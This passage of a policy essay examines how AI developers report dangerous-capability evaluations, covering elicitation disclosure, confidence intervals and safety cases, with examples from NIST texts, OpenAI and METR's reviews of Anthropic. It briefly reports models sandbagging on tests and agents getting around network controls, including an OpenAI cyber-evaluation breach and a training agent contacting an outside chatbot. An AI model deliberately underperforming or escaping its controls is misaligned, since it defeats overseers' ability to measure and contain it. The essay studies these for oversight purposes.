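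Some experts also argued that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would allow researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. That is understandable for security reasons, but readers may come to treat a report with few details as a sign of bad results.

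### Statements by third parties

To limit misuse, STREAM lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has seen it and provides a statement for the report. If only the withheld details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the independent party should confirm in its statement that it was.

This is largely compatible with the forum's tiers, which already allow developers to share such details with governments and trusted researchers. Under STREAM, the public also learns that someone has looked at them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), takes a similar position. It recommends transparency by default, but recommends sharing jailbreaking methods only with trusted parties and giving the public a general description.

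The arrangement works best for plainly dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak. It doesn't settle which other details are sensitive, and STREAM largely leaves that to the developer's reasonable judgment. The forum's second tier could cover almost anything about elicitation beyond general principles, including details of little use to an attacker, such as a token limit. In tests on two simulated computer networks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill. An attacker can use more tokens without reading a safety report, but readers need to know the limit to interpret the score.

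The value of a statement also depends on what the third party did. One that merely confirmed receiving the prompts would tell readers very little. A useful statement about the virology test might read:

> We reviewed the prompts and the fine-tuning data. We then repeated the test without safeguards, using our own prompts and ten times the developer's token budget. The score rose from 55% to 57%. The developer paid for our work but had no control over this statement.

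STREAM does not require the third party to rerun anything, and it has no criteria for deciding whether elicitation was rigorous. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for third-party tests, could fill some of the gaps on independence and access. Even then, other researchers could not repeat the test or look for mistakes the third party missed.

Developers would also need someone with the staff and expertise to do this on a commercial schedule. A government institute is the obvious candidate, but the US center may be unable to help while it lacks a permanent leader. A private evaluator could do the work instead, but if the developer is paying, readers will want to know whether the developer could have switched evaluators after an unwelcome result.

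## What the texts ask developers to report about statistical uncertainty

Even a test with thorough elicitation includes only some of the possible questions. A model that scores 55% on one set of 100 virology questions might score 50% or 61% on another equally hard set, purely by chance. Developers can state in a safety report how large this variation is likely to be, but the texts differ on whether they have to.

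### The interval around one score

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting each question right, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of one result is then p(1 − p). If the questions are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate:

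standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 55% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 45% to 65% and contains the 60% threshold. The invented report correctly says that the model scored below its threshold, but the test doesn't show that the model's true rate is below 60%. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 55% or lower about 18% of the time. The whole interval would fall below the threshold only if the score were 50% or lower.

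Halving a test's standard error takes four times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for choosing a test's size in advance. By the same reasoning, if the virology model's true rate is 55%, the developer needs about 780 questions for an 80% chance that the interval excludes 60%. Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models, requires 969 questions. Tests that depend on expert question writers are rarely that big. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) puts them at tens to hundreds of questions per task.

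The threshold has its own error if it comes from human scores. If ten first-year laboratory staff averaged 60% and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that average would be about 3 points. Combining it with the model's error gives an interval of roughly 12 points either side of the 5-point gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises in its July guidance that human baselines should be statistically robust too.

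Comparisons between test runs have the same problem. In the invented third-party statement, the score rose from 55% to 57% when the third party used its own prompts and a larger token budget. If the two results were separate samples, the interval for the change would be about 14 points either way. Miller recommends comparing the results question by question, since two runs on the same questions tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 10 points either way. The result is still compatible with no change or with a rise of 11 points, so it provides less reassurance about the developer's elicitation than it seems to.

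### Related questions

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. They would not be if the virology test asked five questions about each of 20 failed experiments, because a model that understands an experiment will probably answer several of the questions about it correctly.

Take a group of m questions, each with variance v, where any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's total is mv plus m(m − 1)ρv for the pairs, which equals mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Without the correlation it would be mv. The standard error of the whole test therefore grows by this factor:

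√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, or about 1.7. The standard error rises from 5 points to 8.6, and the interval runs from 38% to 72%. The 100 questions give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

The size of the effect varies a lot between benchmarks. When Miller corrected for related questions, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups of related questions alongside the total number of questions, which STREAM's criterion on uncertainty doesn't include.

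Qiu (2026) checked the formula against real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One experiment used a small model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points. It was 6.6 points when the 100 problems were 5 variants from each of 20 templates. The 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the grouping contained the true score only 69% of the time.

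The correlation within a template was 0.74, so the formula predicted that the standard deviation would double. On data Qiu set aside for checking, it grew by a factor of 2.45. Qiu attributes most of the gap to the limited supply of templates, since a draw of 100 uses up much of the pool and makes the ungrouped score unusually stable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04, and grouping mattered much less.

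A developer therefore has to estimate the correlation, which is hard to do well from a test with only a few groups. Qiu estimated it from other data on the same benchmark and used the estimate to widen the intervals, which then contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time. A developer with a private virology test could do something similar with results from its earlier models.

### Small tests and zero successes

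The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when a model never succeeds. If the model fails all 50 trials of a dangerous task, its observed success rate (p) and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A report could then appear to show with certainty that the model can't do the task.

A better method is to find the highest true rate that could plausibly produce 50 failures. The chance of 50 independent failures is (1 − p)^50. Setting this to 5% gives p = 5.8%, close to the 6% given by the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. (An ordinary two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about 7%.) At a true rate of 5.8%, 20 independent attempts would have a 70% chance of producing at least one success. To get an upper limit of 1%, a developer would need about 300 trials without a success.

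Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates chosen at random, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a simple Bayesian method. They also found that the correction Miller recommends for related questions is unreliable on small tests.

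The choice of method makes little difference to the virology score, for which the Wilson interval is 45% to 64%, but a large difference to a test with one success in 20 trials. For that test, the usual formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%, which includes impossible values, while Wilson gives 1% to 24%. The higher upper limit matters most in a report on dangerous capabilities. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a new statistical model for small tests, but the model doesn't account for shared question difficulty.

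### Running the same questions again

Miller separates differences in difficulty between questions from the randomness in a model's answers to the same question. Repeating a test averages out the randomness but can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. A third of the variance comes from differences between questions and two thirds from randomness in the model's answers. The table uses those shares for a virology model that averages 55%.

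| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run, independent questions | 5.0 points | 45% to 65% |
| One run, 20 groups of 5 questions with correlation 0.5 | 8.6 points | 38% to 72% |
| Ten runs, to estimate performance on similar questions | 3.1 points | 49% to 61% |
| Ten runs, to estimate performance on these 100 questions only | 1.3 points | 52% to 58% |
| Ten runs, wrongly treated as 1,000 independent answers | 1.6 points | 52% to 58% |

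After ten runs, the developer could truthfully publish an interval of 52% to 58% for performance on these 100 questions, and the model would appear to be safely below the threshold. But someone trying to make a virus would have other questions, and the interval for performance on those would still include 60% no matter how many runs the developer did. A reader who sees only "95% CI: 52% to 58%" can't tell which of the last two calculations produced it, or whether it applies to the question they care about.

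### What STREAM requires

Many results come with no confidence interval. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report scores without confidence intervals, and attributes the omission to the cost of running the benchmarks. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found no measure of variability for 21 of 28 reported results.

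STREAM is stricter, requiring a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level, for even half a point on the relevant criterion. Full credit also requires the number of runs behind each statistic, and the uncertainty must appear in text, a table or a clearly labeled graph. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to be able to judge whether a difference from another model or a human baseline could be noise.

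However, they let the developer choose the measure, and the criterion doesn't require an explanation of what the interval covers. This matters in their own sample text, where an imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and multiplying by 1.96 gives almost exactly the interval's margin of error, so the interval seems to reflect only the variation between runs.

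The sample text also reports that the best run scored 68.8%, which was 21.5 points and 7 questions above the average. That implies a test of about 33 questions. Under the assumptions in Miller's example, the interval for similar questions would be about 37% to 58%, twice as wide as the one in the sample. A developer could report either interval and get full credit.

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the highest of two runs will average about 5 points above the mean, the highest of ten about 13 and the highest of 100 about 21. A reader can't interpret the maximum without the number of runs, but a developer can leave that number out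 and still earn half a point.

### NIST AI 300-1 and AI 800-2

NIST's texts differ in how strongly they encourage developers to report uncertainty. The default profile in NIST AI 300-1 makes this information optional, although Amironesei and Dunietz explain that it helps readers judge whether performance claims are stable enough to support deployment decisions.

NIST AI 800-2, the draft on running automated benchmarks, goes further. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its main audience is the technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and its practices are preliminary and voluntary. The last of its three parts is about analyzing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices in detail:

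| Practice | Subject | Some of the draft's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Statistical analysis and uncertainty | Takes account of randomness in the model's answers and of the choice of questions; warns that the analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and test conditions |
| 3.2 | Sharing details and data | Consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals; releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice |
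| 3.3 | Reporting qualified claims | Attach suitable qualifications to claims about the results |

The advice to report results for individual questions could be the most useful to outsiders. If a developer listed which questions the model got right and wrong in each run, and labeled which questions belong together, outsiders could redo all the calculations above. The list wouldn't reveal the questions themselves, so a developer could often publish it even for a weapons-related test.

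A qualified claim about the virology test might read:

> The model scored 55% in one run of 100 questions (95% confidence interval 45% to 65%, assuming independent questions). This result does not show that its accuracy on similar questions is below our 60% threshold.

That is much less reassuring than the original sentence, although the test and the score are the same.

NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. It still seems to be a draft, since the International Network's July guidance, which builds on it, links to the January version. The July guidance advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough questions, but it leaves interpreting results out of its scope, so it does little to fill the gap.

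### NIST AI 800-3 and two meanings of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a research publication numbered NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy," which is performance on a fixed test, from "generalized accuracy," which is performance on all similar potential questions. On a 100-question test, the score can be 55% for both, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions.

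They tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They then compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that estimates the models' abilities and the difficulty of the questions from the data. A basic version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

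Here p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. If a model's ability is 0.2, it has a 55% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 31% chance on one of difficulty 1 and a 77% chance on one of difficulty −1. The method is "mixed" because it treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so it can estimate performance on questions that aren't in the test.

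NIST's *New Report* found that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, made confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. The same calculation gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

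The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and the checks can expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. Different things may be hard for models than for people, or the labels may be wrong.

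For most claims about dangerous capabilities, generalized accuracy is the relevant measure, because people who misuse a model aren't limited to the benchmark's questions. A developer may not need a statistical mixed model to report it, since Bowyer and colleagues' simpler methods may be enough for one AI model and a set of independent questions. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should at least state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they assume. Developers could do this in one or two sentences of a safety report.

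### Princeton's criticism of AI 800-2

In their comment, Princeton University researchers support the draft's structure but object that it concentrates on how often a model succeeds and neglects reliability. They had tested 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, measuring consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

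The researchers' main statistical point is that an average doesn't show the pattern of failures. For example, two agents might each complete half of their tasks, but Agent A always succeeds on the same half, whereas Agent B has a 50% chance on every task. A company can keep Agent A away from the tasks it fails, but can't know when Agent B will fail. The draft presents the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves. They also ask developers to report the variation on each task, the worst outcomes and the range of severity.

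This criticism is mostly about whether a business can rely on an agent, but unreliability has different implications for misuse. If an attacker can try each task five times and recognize a success, Agent A completes 50% of the tasks and Agent B completes 97%, so the less consistent agent is more dangerous. Reporting the variation on each task would therefore be useful in both settings, though readers would draw opposite conclusions from it.

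The draft already mentions sensitivity to prompts and describes measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. The researchers acknowledge that their findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks. Five runs per task would be expensive for long agent tasks and would still not measure performance on tasks outside the benchmark.

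### Errors that no interval captures

A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary by chance, but not whether the test measures the right thing. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman distinguish mathematical reasoning from accuracy on mathematics problems, which is what a benchmark measures. Answering written virology questions likewise differs from doing real laboratory work.

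Mistakes in the answer key can also bias a score. Suppose the key is wrong for 10 of the 100 virology questions. A model that knows 61% of the answers would score about 55% if it never chose an option wrongly marked as correct. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. If the threshold came from people who took the same test, their scores would probably be too low as well, but a threshold from another source would make the model look safer than it is.

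Weak elicitation has a similar effect, because every run will understate the model's ability. Cheating can inflate scores, a problem the US center has studied in tests of AI agents, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*.

A model might also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately answer some questions wrong. Suppose its real accuracy is 65%, but it lowers its score to 55%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the interval would run from 54% to 56%, well below both the threshold and the model's real accuracy. Adding questions would narrow the interval and make the result look more convincing, but would not bring it closer to 65%. Detecting this takes other evidence, such as the model's remarks during the test or a comparison with its behavior elsewhere.

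## Whether a report must argue that the model is safe

A developer can report its elicitation and its statistics in full and still leave readers to guess why it thought the results justified releasing the model. Suppose a safety report contains this passage about attacks on computer networks:

> The model completed none of our 40 simulated attacks. Outside testers worked with it for two weeks and found no serious problems. We monitor accounts for misuse.

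Each sentence is evidence, but the developer hasn't used them to argue that the model is safe. It may believe the model is safe because it can't carry out attacks, or because the monitoring will catch the attackers. Readers need to know which, because the two reasons fail under different conditions. If someone gets the model to complete a simulated attack a month after release, the first reason no longer holds, but the second may.

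### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, the developer must commit to an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this argument must be defensible as well as structured. The top-level claim might be that releasing the model will not give unskilled people serious help with attacks on company networks. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims small enough to check and attaches evidence to each. Assumptions are statements that the argument needs but does not try to prove. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A good safety case includes the known defeaters and the developer's answers to them.

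Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring every offshore installation to have a safety case accepted by a regulator.

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring the idea into AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They count training as part of development, so in their view a developer may owe an explanation long before release.

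Researchers at AISI and elsewhere then wrote out examples. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a case based on control, in which a company argues that an AI agent it uses internally could not leak sensitive data even if the agent tried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a case for a model trained through debate. Much of the value of their sketch is that it shows which research problems would have to be solved before the argument worked.

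### An inability argument, step by step

The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with ways of causing harm, then covers proxy tasks (tests that stand in for the harmful activity), the test conditions and the results. Applied to the invented model, the argument has four steps.

| Step | Possible evidence | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The main cyber danger from this model is unskilled people attacking company networks | Records of past attacks | Skilled attackers may benefit more, because they can work faster |
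| 2. A model that could give unskilled people serious help would complete at least some of the 40 simulated attacks | Experts judge the simulations to be easier than real networks | An attacker may need help with only one stage |
| 3. The testers elicited at least as much ability as an attacker would | No safeguards, 50 million tokens per attempt, further training on cyber tasks | Someone may build better scaffolding after release |
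| 4. The model completed none of the attacks | Logs of every attempt | The model may have failed on purpose |

If the model could do the harmful thing, it would pass some of the tests under these conditions. It passed none, so it can't do it. This argument is only as strong as its first premise, which combines steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of error at 5% for step 1, 20% for step 2, 10% for step 3 and 2% for step 4. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one step is wrong is between 20%, the largest of these figures, and 37%, their sum. The reviewer can be between 63% and 80% confident that the whole argument holds. The model could still be harmless if a step is wrong, so 63% is a minimum for the claim itself. Running 400 simulated attacks instead of 40 would mostly reduce the chance of error in step 4, which is already only 2%.

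Step 2 is the weakest, and I'd expect this to be common in inability arguments.

A developer can improve its elicitation or check its logs, but neither addresses step 2, which is about how a test relates to the outside world. The ideal check would be to run the same simulations on a model that had already helped unskilled attackers, but no such model exists for a new danger. The developer could instead test each stage of an attack separately, which would answer the defeater in the table, or give the model to unskilled volunteers and see how far they get.

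Some developers can no longer use this argument for cyber misuse and have to argue from safeguards instead. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the texts require

STREAM's criteria on interpreting results amount to a lighter version of a safety case, because the developer must connect its conclusions to its evidence, disclose disagreements, and say what would have changed its mind. For the network test, the developer would also have to describe the threat and the elicitation, so readers would have most of the material for steps 1 to 4. But the developer would not have to defend those steps or list its assumptions. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

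The standards-body texts on AI require less. In NIST AI 300-1, risk analysis is a field to fill in, with no requirement to connect its contents to a conclusion about safety. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to justify which controls it includes and excludes, but a justification for each control need not add up to an argument that a particular model is safe. (The EU's code of practice, by contrast, does require developers to justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable.)

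Formal standards bodies have standardized explicit argument in software and systems engineering. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, published in 2011 and revised in 2022, sets minimum requirements for an assurance case, the general term for this kind of argument, whether it concerns safety, security or reliability. It requires a top-level claim, an argument that connects the claim to evidence, and explicit assumptions. The standard comes from SC 7, which, like SC 42, is a subcommittee of JTC 1.

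Consensus procedures therefore don't prevent a standard from requiring an argument. However, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 has no requirements for the quality of an assurance case's contents, so a bad argument can conform if it has the right form. The standard's drafters could also draw on decades of practice in other industries, whereas most of the work on AI safety cases is less than three years old. A profile of the NIST template could still, for example, require developers to include an assurance case that conforms to 15026-2.

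### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

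OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

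The argument has to change as a model moves from research to staff use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet count on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm. Models that staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so isolation offers much less protection and OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. After public release, OpenAI also investigates users for misuse.

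An incident in September shows how a safety case could help with this. On September 20, an agent in a training task got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. An argument that monitoring makes training safe needs at least three sub-claims: that the system notices a breach, that someone or something orders a halt, and that the halt works. In September, the delay came after the system had noticed the breach.

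OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which supports the third sub-claim. It has also made the halt automatic when monitoring detects internet access, which supports the second. A reader who knows only the 35-second figure could easily think it covers the whole response.

These reviews take place inside the company. When OpenAI releases a frontier model, it still publishes a system card with the results of its capability and safety tests, so outsiders may see the evidence without the argument.

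### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is much closer to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend) is based on eight claims, and the report includes a list of limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to be both unknown and pervasive. Its sub-claims draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training methods used for these models, and its alignment tests. Two are that such misalignment is unlikely, and two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

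Whether four modest findings justify a strong conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of this kind of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is fine as it is if the model is misaligned. Four independent findings multiply the odds against misalignment by 81, which reduces its probability to about 0.3%. If all four are in effect the same finding, they multiply the odds by only 3, which leaves the probability at about 8%. A model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine several findings at once, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

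In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, whereas most of Anthropic's eight claims concern alignment and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

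Although both sides rated the risk as low, their disagreement matters for later models. A reason based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, while one based on good safeguards might not. If Anthropic repeated its argument for a stronger model, readers who accepted it the first time would probably accept it again, but those who agreed with METR would not. Readers could not have seen this difference in a report that listed only test results and a risk rating.

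METR (2026) found more basic errors in an earlier review. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR objected that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model was too small, had answer options that were too coarse, and provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also published a second review based on the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

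METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed one step in the argument and pointed to the models' limited capabilities. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found several sub-claims weak and relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

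METR accepted the low-risk conclusion five times without endorsing all the reasoning. This experience supports publishing arguments, since outsiders could identify the steps they doubted and Anthropic could fix some of them. But it also suggests that arguments can't be relied on to prevent a bad release, because METR published its reviews when the models were already in use, and finding a weak argument did not by itself stop anyone from using them.

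Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. It was less open about a related investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers could see METR's conclusions about risk but not check much of the support for them.

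### Objections to requiring an argument

Safety cases can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. The work became a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

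An AI developer has similar incentives, because it may have announced the release date before it writes the argument. It can choose a threat that its model does not pose, or keep adding sub-claims until the conclusion looks secure. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and few readers will check every step.

But companies can also mislead people with evidence presented without an argument. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An explicit argument makes some omissions easier to notice. If a developer claims that its testers were as good as real attackers, readers can ask for the evidence. If it only lists results, they may not realize that it is relying on that assumption. Deciding beforehand which results would block a release would also make it harder to fit the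 argument to the decision. None of this works well unless someone independent looks for ways the argument could fail, as METR did.

The immaturity of the science is a harder problem. The reviewer's error rates in the network example are guesses, and nobody has enough experience with proxy tasks to measure them. If a rule allowed release only after a rigorous safety case, developers might have to stop releasing frontier models, or reviewers might gradually accept weaker arguments as rigorous. This is a serious objection to making approval depend on the quality of the argument while there is so little agreement on how to judge it. It is a much weaker objection to publishing the argument, because readers need to see the assumptions even more when the science is uncertain.

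A short argument would be enough to start with. The developer in the network example could write:

> We released the model because we think it cannot give unskilled attackers serious help. This assumes that our simulated attacks are easier than real ones, which two of our five reviewers doubted. If the model completes any simulated attack in later tests, we will restrict access until we have shown that our monitoring works.

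A standard could require a report to state the reason for release, the most doubtful assumption, any disagreement about that assumption, and what the developer will do if it turns out to be false. A committee could write this rule with "shall" without settling what counts as a good argument, because a reader can verify that a report contains these elements.

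## Which risks and which parts of the system are covered

The short argument in the network example covers only the risk of unskilled people attacking company networks. A developer could satisfy a rule that requires an argument by publishing this one, without mentioning biological weapons or discrimination. Texts on reporting must therefore also specify which harms a report covers and whether it describes the model alone or the whole product.

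### Harms on each side

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, has one of the longest lists of risks. NIST published the final version in July 2024 to accompany its general framework for managing AI risk, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The twelve risks are weapons information, confabulation (false statements a model presents confidently), dangerous or hateful content, loss of privacy, environmental damage, bias, over-reliance on AI, disinformation, cyberattacks, intellectual property infringement, abusive sexual content, and problems with components from other suppliers. The draft paired them with more than 400 actions a developer could take, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*.

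ISO/IEC 42005, which SC 42 produced in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. For a system that approves loans, the assessment could cover the effects on an applicant it turns down and on a neighborhood where it turns down nearly everyone.

Both texts mainly help an organization decide what to look for. Neither sets how much a developer must publish about each harm, so a report could cover copyright in ten pages and weapons in one line. NIST AI 300-1 has no list of harms. Its risk field for models names only one, the generation of illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material, and that advice applies only if the developer fills in the field.

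Most researcher proposals for frontier safety reports focus on severe harms. STREAM covers chemical and biological misuse, and the safety-case papers of 2024 and 2025 deal largely with cyberattacks and with models that escape their developers' control. But the 2019 proposal for model cards was partly about fairness, and called for developers to break down a model's results by characteristics such as age, race and sex.

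STREAM's first version covers part of one of the twelve risks in AI 600-1. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has no criteria for uplift studies or for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or get around its safeguards.

### A narrow draft from NIST and a tiered guide from the Partnership on AI

Standards-body guidance can also cover severe harms. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, addresses the deliberate use of models to threaten public safety or national security. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. It also covers two harms that are already common: child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

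The draft applies to general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and covers only the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. It excludes accidents and smaller specialized models, although NIST acknowledges that many of these models can be misused too. Whether a model is in scope depends on what it could do without its safeguards, so a developer can't take a dangerous model out of scope by adding a filter.

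NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated in January 2025, lists AI 800-1 as a second public draft open for comment until March 15, 2025. NIST does not seem to have published a final version or withdrawn the draft since.

In comments on NIST's first draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked NIST to give priority to high-consequence biological risks and to say more about AI models built for biology. It also asked NIST to either cover accidental misuse or state plainly that the guidance excludes it. The second draft says that accidental harms are outside its scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a nonprofit that works on digital rights, welcomed the clearer limits but pointed out that the draft does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.

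The Partnership on AI tried to avoid choosing between a broad text and a narrow one by varying the advice in its 2023 deployment guidance according to a model's capability, from specialized to frontier, and its type of release. The developer of a small specialized model therefore doesn't have to work through advice meant for frontier laboratories. The type of release matters because someone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, while a developer that keeps the weights can still change the safeguards or cut off a user. The guidance's tiers serve much the same purpose as profiles in AI 300-1, except that the Partnership has already written them.

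### The case for breadth and the case for precision

A document that covers a broad range of risks is useful to hospitals, banks and school districts, which are unlikely to choose a model based on how it scores on virology tests. It can also address harms that are already happening.

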